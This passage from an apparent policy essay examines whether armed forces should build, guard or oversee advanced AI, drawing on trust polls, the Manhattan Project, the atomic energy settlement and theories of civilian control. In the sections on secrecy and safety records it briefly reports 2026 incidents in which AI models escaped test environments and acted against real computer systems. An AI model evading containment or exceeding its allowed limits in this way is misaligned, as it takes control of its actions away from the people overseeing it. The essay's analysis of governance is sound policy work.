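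Some philosophers base the right to govern on what people would agree to under suitable conditions, rather than on their actual consent. High public confidence in the military could then be evidence that citizens would accept military oversight of advanced AI if asked. That evidence would be weak, though, and a legislature could find out more by debating a bill. If the bill passed, the military's authority would come from the vote, and public trust would only explain why it passed.

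David Estlund goes further and argues that a refusal to consent can be invalid if the person ought to have agreed. An advocate could apply this to a company that rejected the only oversight able to prevent a catastrophe. But if the duty to consent comes from the danger, the company would owe it to any competent overseer, even one that few people trusted. Estlund's argument would therefore make premise 4 unnecessary.

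### Trust and secrecy

O'Neill's standard is hard to meet when the institution controls the evidence. An overseer of AI would know things it could not publish, such as how a model helped testers break into a computer network. If it approved a dangerous model or blocked a safe one to favour a supplier, the public might not find out for years and would keep trusting the overseer in the meantime.

People may trust armies partly because they see little of them. *Military and Religious Leaders Emerge as Most Trusted Institutions in Africa*, a summary of Afrobarometer's findings, attributes the army's good standing to people's limited dealings with soldiers, and contrasts this with the closer scrutiny the police receive. If this is right, people trust the army more than the police partly because they have less evidence about it.

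The military's defenders can reply with O'Neill's own argument that deception harms trust more than secrecy does, and that publishing more information does not necessarily help people judge it. Doctors keep secrets and can still deserve trust. There are also good reasons to keep some AI tests secret. A developer that knew the questions in advance could train a model to answer them, and a criminal could learn which attacks work.

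Secret work therefore needs someone independent who can see it and correct it on the public's behalf. In the United States, congressional committees and inspectors general do this for the intelligence agencies. Such checks could make trust in a secret overseer well placed even though most people would never see the evidence. But the overseer would then depend on Congress, so anyone who wants to hand AI to the military because the public distrusts politicians would still need those politicians to make the military's secrecy acceptable.

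### Central banks and courts

Central bankers and judges are the best examples for a defender of premise 4. Voters do not elect the members of the US Federal Reserve's board or the justices of the Supreme Court, yet both groups make decisions that bind everyone. They can do so partly because people trust them. Businesses raise prices less when they expect a central bank to keep inflation low, which makes the bank's work easier. Courts have few means of forcing a government to obey, so they rely on officials and the public to respect their rulings.

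Trust makes these institutions more effective, but their right to decide has other sources. Congress created the Federal Reserve by statute in 1913 and can change or abolish it the same way. The law requires the bank to pursue stable prices and maximum employment, which leaves it considerable discretion but gives it no authority over schools, for example. The bank publishes the minutes of its meetings on interest rates, and its chair answers questions in Congress. Federal judges get their power from the Constitution and from statutes. They decide only the cases that others bring and usually give written reasons in important ones, and higher courts can overturn their rulings.

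Courts and central banks also keep their authority when they lose public trust. Few Americans now have high confidence in the Supreme Court, but lower courts must still follow its rulings. During the euro crisis, more people in the euro area distrusted the European Central Bank than trusted it, yet it kept its legal powers and in 2014 gained the power to supervise large banks. If trust were the source of authority, both institutions should have lost authority as trust in them fell.

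The NSA's new role in testing AI models is narrow, like a central bank's, but its other safeguards are weaker. The role rests on an executive order, which a later president can revoke without Congress, and much of the arrangement is secret. These gaps are less serious while the scheme is voluntary, but they would matter a great deal if the agency could forbid a model's release.

Congress could fill the gaps by defining the overseer's task in law, requiring a public summary of each decision and letting companies appeal to judges with security clearance. Military oversight would then have a much better claim to legitimacy, but a civilian agency working under the same law would have an equal one. Premise 4 can probably support only a modest role for trust, as a possible reason for Congress to prefer the military if the two were otherwise about as good.

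Even after such reforms, armed forces that exceeded their powers would be harder to stop than courts that did so. Alexander Hamilton argued in 1788 that the courts were the least dangerous branch of government because they controlled neither the armed forces nor public money. If judges exceed their powers, the other branches can ignore them. Armed forces therefore need more protection against misuse than courts do, however much people trust them.

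### The popular general

Afrobarometer asked people in 39 African countries whether the armed forces could legitimately take control "when elected leaders abuse power for their own ends". On average, 53 per cent said they could, while 42 per cent said the armed forces should never intervene. Support for military takeovers in such cases was higher among people aged 18 to 35 (56 per cent) than among those over 55 (47 per cent), many of whom may remember earlier military governments.

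This is perceived legitimacy in Weber's sense, and here confidence in an army is close to willingness to be governed by it. But many people who would accept a takeover do not want the army to keep governing. Thirty per cent of all respondents would tolerate a takeover but oppose continued military rule, while 20 per cent would tolerate one and also favour military rule. Afrobarometer's *In Madagascar, citizens want democracy but willing to accept military intervention* reports that 60 per cent of respondents there in late 2024 thought a takeover could be legitimate. Asked what should happen afterwards, 45 per cent said the army should restore civilian rule as soon as possible, 35 per cent preferred a gradual return, and 20 per cent would let the army rule for as long as it thought necessary.

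Soldiers seized power in Madagascar the following year. Yekple and Mitkov (2026) report in *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* that between 2002 and 2020, coup leaders held power for a median of 22 days before transferring it. Coup leaders since then have stayed much longer. The leaders of Chad and Gabon held elections that kept them in office, and by March 2026 none of the other African coups since 2020 had led back to civilian rule. The public had approved of a short intervention, but the soldiers decided how long it would last.

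Thomas Hobbes would have accepted the general's rule, because in his theory people owe obedience to whoever can protect them, even a ruler who took power by threat. This leaves almost no room to distinguish a right to rule from the ability to do so. John Simmons, a follower of Locke, separates whether it is morally better to have an institution from whether that institution has a right to be obeyed, which the general would like to treat as one question. In Simmons's view, an institution gains that right only when people actually consent. The general might therefore be justified in removing a tyrant and still have no right to govern afterwards. An advocate of emergency military control over AI would face the same problem, and would need a law that set an end date and let someone other than the military enforce it.

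### The trusted army of an autocracy

People in autocracies express about as much confidence in their armies as people in democracies do, and in some countries almost everyone trusts the army. In Jordan, trust in the armed forces rose from 90 per cent in 2010 to 97.7 per cent in 2016, while trust in the government fell by about 20 points to 53.3 per cent, according to the Carnegie Endowment. If greater trust gave an institution a greater right to govern, Jordan's army would have one of the strongest claims in the world.

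Few defenders of premise 4 would accept that result. They could say that trust counts only if people are free to learn about an army's failures and to say what they think of it. This condition is sensible, but a confidence poll cannot show whether people have those freedoms. Finding out would require looking at the press, the courts and the treatment of critics, which Locke or Rawls would have examined in the first place.

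Autocracy does not always lead people to approve of army rule. In GAMAAN's *Military rule*, a 2022 survey of Iranians, about 16 per cent called army rule a good way to govern and 64 per cent called it very bad. GAMAAN, a research group based in the Netherlands, polls people anonymously online, so its respondents had less to fear than people questioned by an interviewer.

### The distrusted legislature

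Elected legislatures can have the right to govern without being widely trusted. In Africa, 37 per cent of people trusted their parliament, 24 percentage points fewer than trusted the army, and trust in parliaments had fallen by 19 points since 2011. If trust gave institutions the right to govern, parliaments would have been losing that right to armies.

Most people want elected government even where trust in elected institutions is low. In Afrobarometer's *Africans want elections but don't trust electoral management bodies* (2026), only 38 per cent of people across 38 countries trusted the body that runs their elections, but 74 per cent wanted to choose their leaders through regular, open and honest elections. Across the 24 countries Pew surveyed, a median of 59 per cent were dissatisfied with how democracy was working, VOA reported, although 77 per cent thought representative democracy was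 a good system.

A defender might say that this patience could run out, and that a legislature nobody trusts cannot govern well. Output legitimacy does suffer when people ignore the laws, and support for democracy has fallen steeply in several African countries. But Africans are becoming less willing to give up control in return for results. Afrobarometer found that, across 30 countries, the share who thought it more important for a government to be accountable than to "get things done" rose from 52 per cent in 2011–13 to 61 per cent in 2021–23.

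*The Soldier in the State*, a study of many countries between 2006 and 2021, found that armed forces benefit when trust in partisan institutions falls. If a decade of scandals reduced public trust in a legislature, the army could therefore gain some of that trust without having done anything to earn a right to govern.

In the United States, an unpopular Congress could lawfully give the military a part in overseeing AI, because voters chose its members and can replace them. The military could not lawfully give itself that power, even though it is far more popular.

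## Whether armed forces are suited to build or oversee advanced AI

Premise 5 is the claim that armed forces are suited to a leading role in AI. Even if Congress gave the military that role by a proper vote, the military might do the job badly. Opinion polls have little bearing on this, since an army's popularity is a poor guide to how well it keeps secrets or judges software.

### Proposals for a state project

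Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government AI project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, because officials would come to see it as the decisive military technology. He calls this mainly a forecast, but he also thinks a government project is the only sane option.

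One of his main concerns is theft, as he doubts that a private company could protect its model weights if China's intelligence service made stealing them its top priority. Protection would require extreme vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, work in rooms cleared for secret material, and physical defence of the data centres. He also wants a proper chain of command, and thinks no chief executive should have sole control of something so powerful. He says the courts, laws and professional norms that restrain the armed forces have lasted for centuries, while the special structures that AI companies set up to govern themselves "collapsed the first time they were tested". He is probably referring to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days.

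On safety, Aschenbrenner argues that competition tempts companies to rush, whereas a single national project could use part of its lead over foreign rivals to learn how to control its systems. He is not confident the government would do this competently, and argues only that start-ups look worse.

He expects AI and cloud companies to form something like a joint venture that works for the Defense Department much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, so researchers on his project would not necessarily become soldiers. He suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials. The Pentagon would build the AI through contractors, and the intelligence agencies would guard it. Companies would develop civilian uses privately once the initial danger had passed.

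In November 2024, a congressional advisory body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, made a similar-sounding proposal. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) recommends a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI at least as good as humans at every mental task. The measures are much milder than the name. Congress would let the executive branch sign large multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give the project's supplies a "DX rating", which obliges manufacturers to fill those orders before others. This would make the government a sponsor of private builders, without giving the military authority over policy or over anyone else's models.

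Two reports consider how a national project might work. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) concentrates on espionage and sabotage, so it concerns who should protect the project as much as who should build it. It asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory, a claim that outsiders cannot easily check. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examines a scenario in which the government directly controls AGI development. It recommends that such a project keep assessing whether it can control systems smarter than people, and stay free to abandon rapid development if it cannot.

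By 2026, state control also had supporters who did not want to strengthen the military. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had brought the idea into public debate, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if they fail financially. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, urges the American left to expropriate the industry and objects that the industry is embedding itself in the "Security State". Handing the industry to the Pentagon would presumably defeat his purpose. Both proposals are about who should build AI.

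OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* calls for representative government to decide how society manages frontier risks. The Trump administration has preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, an approach the vice president praised in September, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force is meant to coordinate federal AI policy and dealings with industry, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*.

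None of these proposals would have officers license other people's models. Serious advocates of military leadership therefore mainly want the armed forces to guard or build advanced AI, though they usually want companies to do the actual building.

### What the armed forces would bring

The military's best qualifications are for guarding AI. Armed forces and intelligence agencies have long experience of vetting staff and isolating secret networks, and their own spying can reveal what foreign services are trying to steal. But their record is mixed. The Army used fences and censors to protect Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, yet Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass all passed its secrets to the Soviet Union.

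The NSA's hacking tools are a closer parallel to model weights, since a thief can copy either. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published some of these tools. North Korean and Russian hackers then used one in WannaCry and NotPetya, two of the most damaging cyberattacks on record. Even an agency with better security than any AI company can lose files that would fit on a portable drive.

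Military discipline offers an AI builder people who follow procedures under pressure and clarity about who makes decisions. But a chain of command, like a company, can leave the final decision to one person. Gibbons points out that the US president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, which makes most Americans uncomfortable. She compares this with the power of AI executives to release a model that might eventually harm millions. Aschenbrenner's plan would move the decision from a chief executive to a president. That is an improvement because voters choose the president, but they would still depend on one person's judgement.

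The Pentagon can also pay for research that has no immediate commercial use. From the 1960s its research agency, ARPA, supported AI laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Stanford, decades before chatbots made money. But in 1969 Congress told the Pentagon to fund only research with a direct military purpose, and during the 1970s the agency cut its spending on AI.

The military also has the advantage of being more accountable to the public than companies, which answer mainly to their owners. Congress sets the military's budget, inspectors general can examine its files, and a court martial can punish an officer for neglecting a duty. These checks do not always produce good records. The Pentagon failed every annual department-wide financial audit from 2018 to 2024 because auditors could not get enough reliable evidence about its property and spending.

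### What security officials expect

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 people who work on American national security, including current and former officials, military officers and outside experts. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, collected the answers between April and July 2026 and published them in September. Most respondents had served in the US government, and 47 per cent of those had worked in the Defense Department.

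The survey's respondents estimated the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median estimate was 33 per cent, and 87 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or higher. The middle half of the estimates ranged from 15 to 75 per cent.

Far fewer respondents, 26 per cent, saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Some respondents may have understood "outside human control" to include a gradual loss of oversight, which 39 per cent ranked among the top three threats from AI. Of the 56 who estimated both the risk of catastrophe and the highest risk society should accept, 61 per cent put the risk at or above their own limit.

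These figures do not represent the views of the armed forces. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited through professional networks and sent 350 invitations, so people already worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, published a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. But respondents were divided between speed and safety, with 32 per cent leaning towards safety, 29 per cent towards speed, and 38 per cent choosing a balance.

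Their comments about their own institutions weaken premise 5 more than their forecasts do. They broadly agreed that the government lacks the technical staff to check AI companies' claims and has no adequate independent way to test AI systems. Many thought officials were underestimating the pace of progress. One wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." Several wanted the government and companies to share information and opposed a "Manhattan Project" model, which they thought would deepen the government's reliance on a few firms.

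Many of these officials take the danger seriously, which is a good quality in an overseer, but they say the institutions they know could not yet act on that concern.

### Expertise, secrecy and the interests of a user

AI companies employ most of the leading researchers and control the computing power needed to train frontier models. A military that wanted to build such models would have to hire those researchers or work through their employers. Many would be reluctant to join, since machine-learning researchers expressed low trust in national militaries in 2019. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Maven, then a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse.

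Aschenbrenner's joint venture would partly avoid this problem, because researchers could keep their jobs and colleagues. But the Pentagon would be supervising contractors who understood the systems much better than its own staff. An overseer would need that knowledge even more, because it could not rely on companies to judge themselves. The NSA is probably as well qualified as anyone to test whether a model makes it easier to break into a network, but it has no comparable experience of judging whether a model gives dangerous medical advice.

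Secrecy can make a dangerous project less safe by hiding the danger from its own staff. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled an example from Oak Ridge, the Army's uranium plant in Tennessee. The Army had not told workers what they were making. Officers did not know that uranium dissolved in water can start a chain reaction in much smaller amounts than dry uranium, and the plant was storing large quantities of the solution. A visiting scientist noticed, and Los Alamos sent Feynman to insist that the Army tell the engineers enough to store the material safely.

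A classified AI project would face a similar risk, because outside researchers could not look for faults that the staff had missed. This problem also arises without military control. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August 2026, after several AI models had escaped their test environments, the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers criticised its strategy as "ad-hoc".

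An organisation that wants to use a technology has a reason to prefer lenient rules for it. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend. In a June memorandum, the president told the Pentagon to rewrite its own directive on autonomous weapons. In July the Senate Armed Services Committee, which is outside the Pentagon, approved language barring AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

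A military facing a capable rival may be right to choose speed. CNAS (2026), a defence think tank, calls recent US policy on military AI appropriately urgent. But a department that has chosen to accept imperfect alignment for its own purposes is badly placed to decide how much misalignment everyone else should accept.

Eric Schlosser recounts in *Command and Control* (2013) how engineers at Sandia, a civilian-run weapons laboratory, pressed from the mid-1970s to better protect older nuclear bombs against accidental detonation. The armed services resisted for years, partly because the changes would cost money and take weapons out of service.

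AI companies have the same conflict of interest, since they profit from what they release. The objection is therefore to combining oversight with buying or building AI. The Pentagon is already a large customer, which counts against it as an overseer, and the objection would be stronger if it also built the AI.

### The military's safety record

Advocates of military leadership can point out that the United States has built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons and has never set one off by accident. The political scientist Scott Sagan examined that record in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found many occasions when luck had helped.

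Several false alarms happened during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and raised the alarm for sabotage. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, the signal for fighters armed with nuclear missiles to take off. An officer drove onto the runway and flashed his lights to stop them. Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. A test tape simulating such an attack had been running when a satellite appeared on the radar.

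Sagan used these cases to compare two theories. The sociologist Charles Perrow had argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody foresees and so quickly that nobody can intervene. In such systems, extra safeguards can create new dangers. For example, the Air Force kept a bomber in the air near its early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, so that commanders could find out whether a loss of contact with the radar meant a Soviet attack. In January 1968, a bomber on this mission crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. A nuclear explosion there could have destroyed the radar and looked like a Soviet attack.

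The rival view, high-reliability theory, came from researchers who studied organisations that run dangerous technology with very few accidents. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts spent time on US aircraft carriers, where young crews with high turnover launch and land jets on a crowded, moving deck. They found constant training and overlapping checks. Rank also mattered less in dangerous moments than an outsider might expect, because even the most junior sailor could stop a landing if they saw a hazard.

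The Navy's nuclear reactors are probably the strongest argument for the military. The Navy has run them since the 1950s and reports that none has ever had an accident in which radiation harmed people or the environment. After losing the submarine *Thresher* with 129 people aboard in 1963, it introduced much stricter checks on hulls and pipework. After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, the investigators held up the Navy's reactor and submarine safety programmes as models for NASA, a civilian agency.

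Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the nuclear weapons record better. He also found that organisations often failed to learn from near-accidents because people had reasons to hide them or to describe them as successes. La Porte replied that he and his colleagues had described how some organisations achieve unusual reliability and had never promised that such methods would always work.

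The two sets of cases are consistent because they involve different kinds of work. Carrier crews land aircraft every day and see their mistakes at once, whereas nobody can practise handling a nuclear crisis that way. Reactor crews operate a few well-understood designs and would be among the first to suffer from a failure. The Navy also shares its reactor programme with the Department of Energy, and the programme's engineers can overrule commanders on technical matters.

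Guarding model weights resembles the Navy's work in some ways, since it consists mostly of routines that people can rehearse and inspect. Building or judging new frontier models is closer to Sagan's cases, because developers cannot fully predict how a model will behave, companies replace models within months, and much of the harm from a bad decision would fall on the public.

Companies and civilian agencies have no better record with advanced AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that in several incidents reported in July and August 2026, AI models went beyond the limits of their tests and acted against real computer systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute published reports of such incidents.

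### The Army's atomic bomb

Advocates of a state AI programme cite the Manhattan Project more often than any other precedent. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", as Gibbons notes. The original project began slowly. After Albert Einstein warned President Franklin Roosevelt in 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible, a committee of officials and ordnance officers gave the physicist Enrico Fermi about $6,000 for his research. For months in 1941, the committee ignored a British finding that a bomb could be built. Aschenbrenner himself tells this story to warn that the government may again act late and clumsily.

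Civilian scientists ran American research on the atomic bomb until 1942. Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime science, brought in the Army because the project needed enormous factories, and the Army's engineers had the construction experience and a budget large enough to hide the cost. General Leslie Groves, who had just overseen the building of the Pentagon, took command in September. Less than three years later, his scientists tested a bomb in New Mexico. By then the project had cost about $2 billion and employed well over 100,000 people at its peak.

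The Army relied on civilians for the science, however. Companies such as DuPont built and ran the plants, and the University of California managed Los Alamos. Groves had planned to make the laboratory's scientists Army officers, and its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, was willing to become one. The physicists Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher objected that research could not work under military rank, so Groves gave way and kept the laboratory civilian.

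The project therefore shows that an army can organise, finance and guard a vast technical effort when scientists already have a specific goal and believe that the war depends on it. It is weaker evidence that soldiers can direct research, and it does not show that they can regulate a technology in peacetime, which was the question Congress faced when the war ended.

### The fight over atomic energy

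In October 1945 Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill that War Department lawyers had drafted. It would have transferred the Army's plants and laboratories to a part-time commission with sweeping powers over atomic research. May's committee planned one day of hearings and heard only supporters, including Groves and Bush. After protests it held a second day, when the physicists Leo Szilard and Herbert Anderson testified against the bill.

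Many of the project's scientists were alarmed that the bill was being rushed, that wartime secrecy might continue with long prison sentences for breaking it, and that serving officers could run the new agency. They formed a federation, went to Washington and persuaded newspapers and senators that the bill meant military control. That was an exaggeration, because the bill allowed officers to hold the top posts but did not require it. Other scientists, including Oppenheimer, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, supported the bill at first, partly because they wanted research to resume quickly.

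President Harry Truman's advisers also objected that the president could not have controlled the agency, because he would have had little power to dismiss the commissioners. Truman withdrew his support, and in December Senator Brien McMahon introduced an alternative that left the military almost no formal role.

The military regained some influence early in 1946, when news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that had sought atomic secrets. Senators tightened the bill's rules on secrecy and added a Military Liaison Committee. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, often called the McMahon Act, on 1 August, and the new Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army on 1 January 1947.

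| | May–Johnson bill, 1945 | McMahon Act, 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Nine part-time commissioners, who would choose a full-time administrator | Five full-time civilian commissioners |
| Serving officers | Could be commissioners or administrator | One headed the division for military applications |
| Armed forces' formal voice | Through any officers appointed | Liaison committee, with a route of appeal to the president |
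| Presidential control | Limited power to dismiss commissioners | President appointed commissioners and set weapons production |
| Secrecy | Heavy prison sentences | Strict controls on atomic information, with death as the maximum penalty for betraying it to harm the country |

The liaison committee gave the armed forces a right to know and to object, but not to overrule the commission. The commission had to consult the committee on the military uses of atomic energy. If the committee thought a decision was harmful, it could complain to the service secretaries, who could take the matter to the president.

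Congress chose civilian control in this settlement even though the US Army's reputation was very high. The Army had just helped win the war and had built the bomb on time, but Congress did not treat its competence and prestige as enough to justify continued control.

### Civilians in charge of the bomb

The McMahon Act also gave the civilian commission custody of finished weapons, unless the president ordered otherwise. The armed forces argued that they could not train properly or respond to a surprise attack with weapons that another agency held. In 1948 Truman refused to transfer them. His defence secretary, James Forrestal, wrote in his diary that Truman did not want a "dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one.

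Custody moved to the military anyway, in stages. During the Korean War, Truman gave the Air Force a small number of complete bombs. President Dwight Eisenhower dispersed many more to bases in the United States and abroad, and by the end of the 1950s the armed forces held most of the stockpile. New designs had sealed the nuclear material inside the weapon, so civilians could no longer keep it separately until a crisis. In 1967, President Lyndon Johnson transferred most of the remaining weapons. Feaver, who later studied public confidence in the military, traced this history in his first book, *Guarding the Guardians* (1992).

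Civilians ran the Atomic Energy Commission, but it still spent most of its early effort on weapons, and the US stockpile grew from about 300 warheads in 1950 to more than 18,000 in 1960. The commission also played down the danger that fallout from its tests posed to people living near the Nevada test site. Congress approved compensation for some of them in 1990.

The Atomic Energy Commission was led by civilians, but it had a conflict of interest like the one a military overseer of AI would face. It promoted nuclear power and also judged whether reactors were safe. Critics complained that it put promotion ahead of safety, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave regulation to a separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

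### NASA

The United States made a similar choice about space. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, the American space effort consisted mainly of rival Army, Navy and Air Force projects. President Eisenhower at first leaned towards leaving the space program in the Defense Department, which already had the rockets. In early 1958 the department created ARPA to coordinate the work.

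Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, argued for a civilian agency. He said an open programme would attract scientists, impress other countries and keep exploration from coming second to weapons. Eisenhower, a retired five-star general, agreed. The law he signed in July 1958 created NASA but left the Defense Department in charge of space activities that were mainly for weapons, military operations or national defence. Spy satellites therefore stayed secret and under military and intelligence control.

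NASA and the military continued to depend on each other. NASA's first astronauts were military test pilots, and they flew on rockets that had begun as missiles. The Army kept its best-known team of rocket engineers, led by Wernher von Braun, until 1960. NASA started with staff and laboratories of its own, because it absorbed the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a civilian research body with about 8,000 employees.

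Civilian agencies are not necessarily safer, as NASA's later record shows. Investigators blamed the loss of the space shuttles *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003 partly on managers who had grown used to warning signs, a habit that Sagan also found in the Air Force.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The clearest difference between the atomic bomb in 1945 and AI today is who owns the technology. In 1945 the government owned the bomb plants, the uranium and the designs, so Congress only had to choose which officials would run them. Today private companies own the models and much of the computing power. If the government took them, it would have to pay compensation or fight in court, and researchers could resign. Even Aschenbrenner notes that his contractor model would be "unprecedentedly privatized" for such a dangerous technology, since companies that make parts for nuclear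 weapons are never allowed to possess a complete one.

AI also has far more uses than an atomic bomb or a moon rocket. The McMahon Act could make the government the sole owner of bomb material because almost nobody else needed it. Congress had to loosen the law in 1954, when companies wanted to build nuclear power stations. NASA and the Pentagon could divide space by purpose because a spy satellite and a weather satellite are separate machines, but a student and an intelligence analyst may use the same AI model. Gibbons cites two experts who argue that nuclear technology has no equivalent to releasing such a capability to the public, where much of the harm would come from what users later do with it. A military overseer of frontier models would therefore regulate their use in schools and hospitals as well as in weapons.

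The liaison committee is the part of the atomic settlement that transfers best to AI. A civilian overseer could be required to consult the armed forces about threats that only they can see, while civilians kept the final decision. The military could guard the most sensitive models, as it guarded weapons it did not control.

The hardest condition to reproduce for AI is the time the United States had to decide who should control atomic energy. Congress took ten months to settle the law, and the new commission took control five months after that. During those 15 months the country had only a handful of bombs and no nuclear rival. AI companies may release several new models in that time. A government that decides in a hurry will probably turn to whichever organisation already has cleared staff, secure buildings and money, as Bush turned to the Army in 1942, even if another would be better suited.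 Eisenhower had a choice in 1958 because a capable civilian body already existed. For AI, the nearest American equivalent is CAISI, which still depends on voluntary agreements to test the companies' models.

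## What military leadership of AI would do to civilian control

The sixth premise is that military leadership of AI is compatible with civilian control and with peace. Civilian control can fail if officers become independent of elected leaders, or if elected leaders turn an obedient force against their rivals and the public. Advanced AI could make both failures more likely, and some measures that prevent the first would make the second easier.

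Theorists of civilian control have mostly worried about officers. *Right or Wrong?* (Feaver, 2025) describes their central problem as how to have a military strong enough to protect society but obedient enough not to threaten it.

### Three theories

In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), the political scientist Samuel Huntington proposed a bargain between politicians and military officers. Politicians decide whether to fight and for what purpose, and leave officers free to run their own profession. In return, officers stay out of politics and obey whoever legitimately holds office. Huntington called this objective control, and thought it would limit the military's political power while keeping it effective in war.

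The bargain would work if the military only guarded AI, because protecting a data centre from saboteurs is a professional task and politicians could leave most of the details to officers. But deciding which AI models hospitals, newspapers and rival companies may use is political, and officers who made those decisions on their own authority would no longer be staying out of politics. The theory most sympathetic to military autonomy therefore gives a reason to keep officers from regulating civilian AI.

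Huntington's account is nearly circular. *Agency Theory*, an article on whether these ideas suit African democracies, points out that he defines professional officers partly by their readiness to obey civilians, so professionalism can hardly explain why they obey. Kohn objects on more practical grounds that leaving officers alone may keep them out of politics but also reduces civilian control over military affairs. If the military led AI, those affairs would include the country's most powerful technology.

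The sociologist Morris Janowitz took a different view in *The Professional Soldier* (1960). He thought that the line between war and peace was blurring and that armies were becoming more like police forces. Soldiers would need to understand politics and absorb their society's values, and they would obey civilians because they shared those values. On this view, officers who studied at civilian universities and worked alongside outside researchers would be safer supervisors of AI than a closed unit on a secret base. But secrecy is one of the main reasons people give for involving the military. Janowitz's kind of control also works only on people, so it would weaken as the military replaced analysts and operators with software.

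Feaver thinks both theories rely too heavily on what officers believe. His own theory, set out in *Armed Servants* (2003), treats civilians as an employer and the military as an employee who knows more about the job. Economists call the employer a principal and the employee an agent. An agent who pursues the principal's goals is "working", and one who does not is "shirking". If officers licensed AI models and wanted to keep a new one for military use, they might exaggerate the danger of releasing it. That would be shirking, even if they worked hard and acted for the good of the country, because civilians had not chosen that goal.

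*Agency Theory* compares the problem to hiring a mechanic. A driver who does not understand engines depends on the mechanic to say what is wrong, and the mechanic earns more from a bigger repair. Civilian leaders are in the same position when they ask officers how serious a threat is or what a mission would cost. They may still overrule the advice because, in Feaver's phrase, "civilians have the right to be wrong", and voters can hold them responsible for the mistake.

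### The agency model in numbers

In Feaver's theory, officers deciding whether to obey consider how likely civilians are to discover disobedience and what would happen if they did. Suppose officers would gain 10, in budget or influence, by disobeying and would lose 40 if punished. If civilians have an even chance of discovering disobedience and always punish it when they do, the expected loss is 0.5 × 40 = 20, which is more than 10, so the officers obey. If secrecy cuts the chance of detection to 0.2, the expected loss falls to 0.2 × 40 = 8, which is less than 10, so the officers would gain by disobeying.

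Most models of employers and employees assume that punishment follows automatically from detection. Feaver drops this assumption, because civilians may be unable or unwilling to punish an army. The expected cost then depends on a third number:

chance of detection × chance of punishment once detected × cost of punishment

High public confidence in the military makes politicians less likely to punish disobedience, since punishing a trusted institution risks losing them support. If disobedience has a 50 per cent chance of being detected and politicians punish only 40 per cent of the cases they discover, a penalty of 40 units falls to an expected penalty of 8.

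| Situation | Chance of detection | Chance of punishment once detected | Expected cost | Result when disobedience gains 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open work, firm politicians | 0.5 | 1.0 | 20 | Officers obey |
| Secret work, firm politicians | 0.2 | 1.0 | 8 | Officers disobey |
| Open work, reluctant politicians | 0.5 | 0.4 | 8 | Officers disobey |
| Secret work, reluctant politicians | 0.2 | 0.4 | 3.2 | Officers disobey |

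With these payoffs, the two chances multiplied together must exceed 0.25. Secrecy alone can keep the product below that level. When the chance of detection is 0.2, even politicians who always punish would need a penalty above 50. Public confidence may also reduce the penalty. A president who dares not dismiss a popular general might settle for a private rebuke, equivalent to a penalty of only 15, and a 0.5 chance of that penalty is too little to deter the general.

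The numbers are invented, and officers rarely think of obedience as a bet. Feaver allows for this by counting honour among the things officers value, which lowers what they gain by disobeying. If honour halves the gain to 5, an expected punishment of 8 is enough to deter them. Professional ethics can then make up for secrecy or for timid politicians, but not for both, which together reduce the expected punishment to 3.2. Huntington and Janowitz were right that officers' beliefs matter, but the model suggests that civilian control of a trusted military working in secret would depend unusually heavily on those beliefs.

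### Finding out

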